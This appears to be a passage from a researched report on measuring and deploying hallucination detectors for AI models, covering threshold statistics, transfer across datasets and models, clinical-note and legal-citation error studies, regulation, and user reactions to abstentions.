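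The share of errors in a benchmark also affects any detector trained on it. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a detector trained on data in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations. The detector overestimated how much was hallucinated in answers that were mostly sound. A detector trained on summaries with few hallucinations made the opposite mistake. A threshold that worked on a benchmark is therefore likely to be wrong for an assistant with a different hallucination rate, even if the detector still ranks claims well.

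### Transfer to new data and new models

Often the ranking gets worse as well. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improved on ordinary probes by adding a few learned inputs to the text the model reads. Trained and tested on the same kind of question, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 on school mathematics and 0.84 on medical exam questions. Mrykhin and Malykh then trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the third.

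| Dataset left out of training | Linear probe | Prompt embedding probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Medical exams | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| School mathematics | 0.57 | 0.52 |

This was a hard test, because short facts, multiple-choice answers and worked solutions have little in common, and the researchers used a different model for it. But Dubanowska and colleagues saw similar drops between datasets that are more alike. Their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages.

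The probes by Rathmayr and colleagues did better. They were trained only on RAGTruth, and on another benchmark, HaluEval, their AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't apply to them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector tested on "summarisation" will work on its discharge summaries.

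How well a detector transfers between models probably depends on whether it still reads the hidden states of the model it was trained on. Two studies kept that model and changed only which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost little accuracy, and Rathmayr and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.02 AUROC when the answering model was unfamiliar. In a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), researchers moved three established detectors between models of about 8 billion parameters, and their accuracy fell to near-random levels. Those detectors had to read another model's hidden states, in which the same number can mean something else.

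An operator who replaces the assistant's model may therefore be able to keep a detector that has its own reading model, if they retest it, but a probe on the assistant's own hidden states needs retraining. Smaller changes can also reduce a detector's performance. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran their reading model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

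### How many labelled examples a test needs

Suppose an operator has fixed a threshold and wants to show that the false-positive rate is at most α. If the true rate were higher, the chance that *n* independent correct examples would all pass without an alarm would be less than (1 − α)^*n*. Once that figure is no more than δ, a run without a single false alarm supports the claim with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for *n* gives

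*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

An operator needs 59 correct examples to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%.

Gao gives the same formula for the minimum number of examples needed to choose a threshold from data. With 59 correct examples, but not with 58, the operator can set the threshold at the highest score among them and be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. This threshold is usually stricter than necessary. Its false-positive rate averages about 1.7%, so the detector misses hallucinations it could catch at a 5% rate. More examples allow a less strict threshold. With 93, the operator can use the second-highest score, and with 1,000 the 39th-highest, which flags 3.8% of the sample.

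The examples have to be independent, and claims from the same answer usually are not. They also have to match the unit the system acts on. If one alarm stops a whole answer, false alarms add up over its claims, so the operator needs 59 flawless answers, each represented by its highest-scoring claim. This test does not measure recall, so a threshold can meet the limit on false alarms and still miss almost every hallucination.

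The same formula applies to misses, with known hallucinations in place of correct examples. Showing a miss rate under 1% requires testing the detector on 299 hallucinations without a miss. If 2% of claims are false, experts have to label about 15,000 claims to find that many, which takes 500 hours at two minutes each. If the detector misses one, the test needs 473 hallucinations, or nearly 24,000 labeled claims.

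Few detectors could pass such a test at a tolerable false-positive rate, since even the best probes miss more than a quarter of hallucinations in long answers. Measuring recall is more realistic than proving that it is nearly perfect. If a detector catches 70 of 100 hallucinations, its true recall is probably between 60% and 78%. Finding 100 hallucinations takes about 5,000 labels at the same base rate.

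Some ways of collecting hallucinations take less work but have drawbacks. Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. If experts check only claims with high risk scores, they will find hallucinations quickly but not the ones the detector missed, so the measured recall will be too high.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), uses a labelled sample to choose a threshold that keeps an average loss below a limit. The operator first defines the loss. It might be 1 if the user receives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when the system withholds the answer. The method then picks the most permissive threshold at which

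*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R* + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *R* is the average loss on the *n* labelled answers and *B* is the largest possible loss, in this case 1. The second term allows for the next answer having that largest loss. With 199 labelled answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1) / 200 is 5%.

The guarantee limits the expected loss on the next answer to 5%. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could be shuffled in among the labelled ones without making any statistical difference. In practice, future questions and answers have to resemble those in the test. The 5% is also an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so the threshold from one sample can have a higher risk, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains. This guarantee is weaker than 95% confidence, which is why 19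 examples instead of 59 can be enough for a 5% limit.

The 5% limit in this example applies to the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. If the system answered only 10% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the limit. A user would care more about the error rate among the answers given. But the basic method requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and this error rate can rise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one fix, which replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold.

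Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, took another route to the error rate among the answers given. The procedure starts at the strictest threshold and works down, adding a margin for chance to the observed error rate, and stops at the first threshold that fails. Kotte also gives a simple check to make beforehand. If a model's error rate is μ and the target is α, then even a perfect detector has to withhold at least this share of answers:

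(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Even with a perfect detector, a model that is wrong 24% of the time has to withhold about 16% of its answers to reach a 10% error rate, and with a real detector it has to withhold more.

Kotte tried the procedure on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At targets of 20% or stricter, the most successful version could certify a threshold for only 80 of them, mostly because the models made too many errors. When it certified a threshold, the target held on further data from the same dataset in all but one of 409 cases over five random splits.

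The guarantee often failed when the data changed. When Kotte split datasets in order, for example by publication date, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases. An adaptive method, which moves the threshold after each labelled answer, reduced that to one. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, both methods missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Average error on the new data was at least 40%, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to reach the 10% target.

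A stricter monitor, which releases answers only while it can certify the risk, had no violations in those 16 cases. But it needs labels showing whether withheld answers were right. Kotte proves that if an operator checks only the answers that users see, no method that releases any answers can guarantee the target against every possible change in the data. Experts should therefore also label some of the withheld answers.

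A related method filters individual claims out of an answer. For each labelled question, it finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. With 50 questions and a 90% target, the operator then uses the 46th-lowest of these thresholds. At least 90% of filtered answers should then contain no false claim, and an answer with no claims left counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes clear that this doesn't mean 90% of the claims in an answer are true.

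Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this method on assistants that answer from documents. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a small Qwen model, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled sample restored factuality to the target, but left far more answers empty.

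### A test sequence for live use

An operator should begin with a random sample of real questions, the current assistant's answers to them, and expert labels. The best evidence for using local data comes from training detectors. Rathmayr and colleagues found that about 15,000 answers labelled by people who had the source documents made better training data than 100,000 to 429,000 answers labelled automatically without them. Detectors trained on the human-labelled set scored 0.16 to 0.24 higher in AUROC, and 0.08 to 0.21 higher after the researchers removed the largest of several other differences between the two sets. Labels from a language model are cheaper but contain errors, as Obeso and colleagues found with theirs. If two experts label some of the same answers, the operator can measure how much they agree.

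The operator should then fix the threshold on one part of the sample and measure recall and the false-positive rate on the rest. Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it is. Rathmayr and colleagues measured a similar effect in their own work. Using the test data to weight two detectors added almost nothing to the AUROC but raised F1 at the fixed threshold from 0.804 to 0.820.

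The next step is silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode. The detector scores live answers, but users don't see the scores and no answers are blocked. Experts later label a sample of flagged and unflagged answers. The detector doesn't protect users during this period, so the assistant has to be safe enough without it, or its answers have to be hidden from users too.

The published evidence for this step comes from other medical software. In one example, *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The program had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original data, but 0.50 on new patients in the same hospital. At the threshold chosen in advance, it flagged all 523 of the new patients' kidneys.

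The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and that more of the affected kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for this hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After retraining with the new data, the program reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial, with a recall of at least 97%, although it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. A hallucination detector could fail in the same way if, for example, a hospital's software strips the headings from documents before the detector reads them.

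Silent running is not yet a standard procedure. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Most reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the software's outputs against what was true of the patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in Britain's National Health Service ran a chest X-ray tool silently and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. Published silent trials of hallucination detectors are hard to find.

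The operator should also break down the results by user group and topic, because a detector can do well on average and still fail for one group. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) does this for languages. It measures how far a detector's AUROC in each language differs from its English value, and compares that with the difference in the model's accuracy. Kwong and colleagues reported results by sex, affected side and ultrasound machine. Recall was at least 96% in every group, and 100% for girls. But only six of the girls' kidneys in that trial needed surgery, and by the formula above, finding six out of six is compatible with a true recall as low as 61%. To show a recall of 95% for each of ten groups, an operator would need at least 59 hallucinations from every group.

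Finally, the operator has to repeat the test after every update to the assistant's model, the detector, the prompts or the document collection. The transfer studies give good reasons for this. Reusing a saved set of labelled questions reduces the work, although experts still have to label the new answers. There is much less evidence on how well organisations do this retesting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice. An operator who buys both the assistant and the detector as online services may not know when one of them has changed, so the contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

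## What do medicine, law and regulators demand?

The main laws and guidance call for accuracy, testing and human oversight, but they set no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate for hallucination detectors. Operators have to decide for themselves whether a detector's measured rates are good enough. Studies of clinical notes and legal research can partly inform that decision by showing how common errors are and how much harm they could do. The studies also raise doubts about the usual safeguard of having a professional read the draft before signing it.

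### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed beforehand, but lets them choose the thresholds. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

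These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Medical software is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone qualifies for a benefit is also high-risk, as is AI that helps judges research the law. A law firm's AI research tool is not, and a chatbot that only explains the rules for a benefit may not be either. Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties would start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

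In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A detector that shows the line in the patient's record that contradicts the AI's output gives clinicians more to review than one that shows only a risk score. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, discussed generative AI with its outside advisers in 2024. It pointed out that a hallucination can change what a product does, since software meant to summarise a consultation might produce a diagnosis nobody had raised.

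England's health service published guidance in 2025 on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Under the guidance, organisations should assess the risks to patients before using a scribe, and clinicians should review each draft.

Researchers have not agreed on a number either. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) uses an AUROC of 0.75 as a reference point for comparing detectors, but calls it a heuristic that nobody has validated clinically. There is also little research to base a number on. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, a review of 30 such studies found only two that tested a model on data from outside institutions or populations and only one that analysed the risks to patients.

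### How often AI-written clinical notes are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. Fifty doctors took part, with two comparing each sentence with the transcript and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). They classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

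The doctors also found that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and classed 286 of these omissions as major. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

The detector from the earlier examples has 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. At this low base rate, it would flag about three sentences in an average note, and only about one flag in eleven would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1%.

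The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. In one set of 25 notes, GPT-4 produced one major hallucination when the researchers gave it detailed style rules and told it to mark missing details as unknown. It produced 25 major hallucinations when they had it break the transcript into separate facts before writing.

Counting by note instead of by sentence gives higher figures. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis rated an AI scribe's draft notes from their own consultations. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained a hallucination. About 5% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and typically rated the notes a few hours after the visit, so they may have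 missed some errors. In another trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including wrong medications and drug allergies.

The newest large audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found more errors. It ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors. Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute each error that looked important, and a third model broke ties. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one of these errors was upheld.

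One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Some errors would be rarer in a hospital, where the scribe could take the patient's name and sex from the record. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

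These rates depend strongly on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing models a lenient instruction instead of a strict one on about a fifth of the notes, the share of suspected errors that the review confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A physician on the team judged a mixture of confirmed and rejected errors without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors and all nine rejected ones. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

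*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* mentions studies that report hallucination rates in medical summaries ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. A hospital therefore can't take its base rate from the literature, and when a supplier quotes an error rate, the hospital should also ask for the reviewers' instructions.

Physicians' notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by an AI scribe company that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. Physicians would therefore also fail a standard that allowed no errors. It would be fairer to require that the scribe, its detector and the clinician together do at least as well as a clinician alone.

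### Grading errors by harm

The cost rule requires an estimate of how bad a missed error would be, and harm grades are medicine's closest equivalent. Taylor's team asked physicians to grade each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). The examples below are from their study.

| Grade | Error in the draft |
|---|---|
| 0 | Advice on substance abuse that the clinician did not give |
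| 1 | Irrelevant details, such as the patient's ability to use a computer |
| 2 | Electrocardiogram results reported as echocardiogram results |
| 3 | A false statement that the patient was taking methadone |
| 4 | An instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan |
| 5 | No mention of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed |

The physicians graded 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions at 4 or 5. As in Asgari's study, hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be serious.

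Asgari and colleagues used a second scale for major errors, modelled on the certification of medical devices. Its five classes, from minor to catastrophic, reflect both how many patients an error affects and how badly. An error that could kill one patient is "major", and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". The number of patients matters more for software than for a single doctor, because the same fault can recur in thousands of notes.

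Graders often disagree about whether an error matters clinically. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 clinical reviewers whether errors planted in medical answers could change a diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors, and they agreed on 69% of them. Most of the disagreement concerned errors such as invented evidence and overconfidence, which affect the reader's trust in the advice more than they affect the advice itself.

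Written criteria seem to help AI models agree on how important a clinical detail is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study to the scribe audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) first had two models grade the importance of clinical details without shared criteria. The models agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric the kappa was 0.66, although the second test also used a different pair of models and more items.

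A program can also estimate potential harm from an answer's wording. *Beyond Accuracy: Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Hallucinated Medical Advice* (Doshi, 2026) proposed a score that counts phrases such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses and calls to seek urgent care. It gives more weight to potentially more harmful phrases and adjusts for the answer's length. Doshi tried the score on answers that three small, old models gave to 200 invented patient questions. The largest model gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and the mid-sized one in 2.5%, a difference that a plain count of factual errors would not reveal.

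The score doesn't measure whether the advice is right. "Go to the emergency room" counts as risky even for a patient who should go, and Doshi doesn't recommend the score as a detector or a deployment threshold. The score could still help an operator choose thresholds. For example, a sentence that contains a dose could get a stricter threshold than one about the patient's job.

Standard medical benchmarks are a poor substitute for this kind of grading. HealthBench, for example, scores each answer against criteria that physicians wrote for that question. Farrow and colleagues planted a single error in otherwise unchanged answers by OpenAI's o3 model and scored both versions. The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half, the scores favored the original only slightly more often than chance (AUROC 0.60). In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the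 safe one.

The reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs could change treatment, but the rubrics were among the worst at catching these errors. Rubric writers can't foresee every number a model might get wrong. A high score on a rubric-based benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a supplier's assistant rarely makes dangerous mistakes.

### Detectors on clinical text

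VeriFact, a research system from Stanford, checks text about a patient against that patient's medical record. It splits the text into statements, retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each one, and has a Llama model decide whether the facts support it. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about the hospital stays of 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and additional physicians settled their disagreements.

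On sentences from AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the final consensus labels 92.7% of the time. The paper compares this with the highest agreement between clinicians, 88.5%, and suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the 88.5% is for short single claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8%. The comparison also favours VeriFact because it measures the system against a consensus and the clinicians against one another. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a checker that approved everything would also have scored well.

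The clinicians agreed much less about the statements that a detector is meant to find. Agreement was only 34% on claims in AI-written summaries that at least one clinician marked as unsupported, so a recall figure based on one clinician's labels is unreliable. Collecting more labels takes a lot of time, since the clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this project, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. Like other detectors that rely on a source, VeriFact will also approve claims that repeat the source's errors, such as an old misdiagnosis copied from note to note.

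Detectors raised many false alarms in other tests on medical text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a claim checker on answers about European heart guidelines. The best version caught 47 of the 59 answers that contained hallucinations, but only about half of the claims it flagged were hallucinated.

Farrow and colleagues ran a simplified version of SAFE, the web look-up system, on 380 answers, each with a planted error that the rubrics had missed. It found about 78% of the errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals for mistakes, so some of those flags may have been correct.

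Medical detectors also transfer poorly, even between types of medical questions. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), detectors for the medical model PMC-LLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.78 on the type of question they were trained on. On the other types they scored between 0.41 and 0.57, close to chance.

Omissions are the hardest errors to detect. An AI judge that reads both the transcript and the note could in principle notice a missing fact. To test this, Fox and colleagues took accurate notes and removed, added or changed a fact. They then tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times they ran. The judges scored the altered note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where chance would give 50%.

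In practice, a detector receives only one note and must either flag it or not. The table shows how well the best of the eight judges did this, along with two methods designed to find omissions. The first row comes from a separate set of texts that physicians had labelled, with no transcript to check against.

| Method | Type of error | Flawed notes flagged | Good notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
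| Best ordinary judge | Wrong statements | 51% | 10% |
| Best ordinary judge | Omissions | 8% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check them, in one prompt | Omissions | 37% | 6% |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | Omissions | 25% | 3% |

Asking whether anything is missing gives a model no particular text to check. The two better methods list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. They still missed most omissions, especially when the note also mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. The thresholds set on the test notes didn't work for the commercial scribes' notes, so the researchers had to set them again. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs its own AI judges. The study included one of them, which did no better than the others at finding omissions.

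A hospital that buys a detector for AI-written notes should therefore ask for separate figures for false statements and omissions. A single recall figure, measured mostly on false statements, would hide that the detector can hardly detect omissions, which are more common.

### Legal research and invented citations

Legal publishers have tried to prevent hallucinations by having the model search a database of cases and statutes before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with more than 200 legal questions. Some of the publishers had advertised their citations as free of hallucinations, but the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's tool was the most accurate, answering 65% correctly. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool answered 42% correctly and hallucinated nearly twice as often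 as the other legal tools. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, answered incompletely or declined to answer more than 60% of the questions. All of these products have since changed, so the figures describe earlier versions.

Magesh and colleagues' definition of hallucination is still useful. It covers answers that contain false information and answers that wrongly claim a source supports a statement. The second kind of error is much harder to detect than an invented case. A program can check whether a case exists by looking up its name and number in a complete database. Checking whether the case supports the point requires a reader to find the relevant passage and work out what the court decided, which may differ from what one side argued or a dissenting judge wrote. The reader also has to check that the decision applies in the right jurisdiction and that no later court has overruled it.

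In one test, the LexisNexis tool relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and did apply that standard, but the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A program that only looked up the citation would have passed the answer, and one that compared the answer with the text of *Casey* might have too, because only the later decision shows that the standard no longer applies.

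Courts have mostly punished the simpler error of citing cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. By May 2024, according to Magesh and colleagues, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. In 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fictitious cases could face proceedings for contempt of court. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly false citations. The database can't show how common the problem is because it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

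Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a newer test developed with the legal AI company Harvey, checks for subtler errors. It gives AI agents 120 legal tasks, such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover. Three AI judges mark each piece of work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. Work gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, don't reduce the score.

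The table shows five of the leading models in early December 2026. Each model's score is the average share of judges who found that its work met every criterion, and any task with a material hallucination counts as zero.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
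| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, but it also had the most material hallucinations, more than 50 times as many as Astra for Law. A law firm that chose among these models by the criteria alone would have picked the least trustworthy one. The medical rubrics had the same weakness, because a list of what a good answer should contain does not cover unexpected false statements.

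A tool could hallucinate rarely and still score poorly. Astra for Law made about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks, but it scored only 20.8% because most of its work failed at least one criterion. The check may have missed some hallucinations, so the true counts could be higher.

Harvey's own studies found that hallucinations strongly influence which drafts lawyers prefer, and the rule of giving no credit to flawed work reflects that preference. The rule is probably too strict for a firm deciding whether to use a tool, because a lawyer can still correct a draft that contains one error. The separate count of material hallucinations is more useful to such a firm because it shows roughly how much correction to expect.

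### Who bears the error, and who can catch it

Opposing lawyers and the judge can look up the citations in a court filing and have strong reason to do so, which makes an invented case fairly easy to discover. The lawyer who signed the filing faces the sanction, though the client may also be harmed by delay or a weaker case. By contrast, no opponent checks a contract summary that stays inside the firm, and an error in it may go unnoticed until a dispute years later.

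The patient bears the harm from an error in a clinical note, and the clinician who was in the room is the best person to catch it. A false statement becomes harder to catch after the clinician signs the note, because the clinician's memory of the visit fades and later readers usually have only the note.

How carefully clinicians check drafts is uncertain. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians typically changed 9% of the words in a draft and signed 15% of the drafts unchanged, though some of those may have needed no changes. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-written messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. They caught omissions about as often as false statements, so they can find some errors that an ordinary AI judge would miss.

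People who ask a company or government office a question often have no source to check the answer against. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. He bought tickets and learned that this was wrong only when the airline rejected his claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told customers, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

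The three settings therefore need different detectors. A law firm can easily look up every citation automatically, and should spend most of its effort checking whether each source supports the point. A hospital needs a detector that raises few false alarms, because they would distract clinicians from the rest of the note. In a public service, the detector may be the only check before someone acts on the answer, so high recall matters most where a wrong answer could make someone lose a benefit or miss a deadline.

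## How do people react when an assistant does not answer?

A public service that raises its detector's recall will usually leave more questions unanswered, and people dislike that. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues report that people were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, although on average they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. But participants lost nothing by believing a false answer, and nobody told them during the session which answers were false. Experiments in which people act on an AI's advice reveal harm that satisfaction ratings would miss.

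### What people say they want

When researchers ask in general terms, people say they want accuracy and help about equally. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated the importance of various qualities of an AI's responses from 0 to 100.

| Quality | Average importance |
|---|---|
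| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 |
| Safe | 80.5 |
| Covers multiple viewpoints | 76.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 |

People didn't have to choose between the first two items, and the second item combines being factual with being informative. An abstention contains no falsehood but doesn't inform anyone, so a score of 88.7 doesn't show whether people would want one.

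The same people then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and they scored each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues found that an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with scores 5.6 points higher, while the same increase in refusal or disclaimer phrases was associated with scores 2.1 points lower. Phrases of caution made almost no difference. The penalty for refusal phrases was still 0.8 points when participants compared two responses from the same model, so it doesn't arise only because weaker models refused more often. The penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may expect some reticence.

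The measure counts phrases and groups abstentions with safety refusals and the stock disclaimers common in 2023 chatbots, so the 2.1 points do not show the effect of a complete non-answer.

Participants' stated priorities had some effect on their scores. People who ranked a quality highly gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong in that quality. These priorities seem sincere, but people could reward a quality only if they perceived it. They considered longer responses more factual, while the density of names and numbers, which the researchers had picked as a rough sign of factual content, hardly affected that judgment. The analysis doesn't include a measure of whether the responses were true, so it can't show how much people reward accuracy itself.

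### A false answer beats no answer

Nahar and colleagues controlled which answers were true. In February 2026 they recruited 599 adults in the United States, nearly three quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant saw 18 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers or whether lawyers may lie for their clients. When participants clicked an arrow, a response appeared as if an AI were typing it.

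GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the responses in advance, including a correct and a false answer to each question. The researchers asked for false answers that were believable. One false answer, for example, was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it benefits the case. When the system abstained, the response was "I'm unable to answer that question" or something very similar. Some participants also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

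The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group saw no abstentions, and the other four saw either two or four, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining answers among the 18 responses were correct and half were false. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Abstentions | Reason given | Correct answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
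| 0 | – | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 | No | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 | Yes | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 | No | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

False answers beat abstentions in every group, by between 1.1 and 1.8 points. An unexplained abstention scored close to the lowest rating possible.

Participants also rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, giving correct answers an average of about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements, and that people value a definite response even when it may be wrong. Their example is someone who asks what the capital of Pennsylvania was in 1850 and prefers the wrong answer "State College" to "I'm not confident enough to answer".

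That reading is plausible, but the numbers also fit a less surprising one. A score of 3.1 is in the middle of the scale, so the average participant thought the false answers were fairly accurate, though less so than the correct ones, and may have been fairly satisfied with them for that reason. The averages don't show how satisfied people were with answers they felt sure were false. To find that out, the researchers would have to compare abstentions only with answers that a participant had rated 1 for accuracy.

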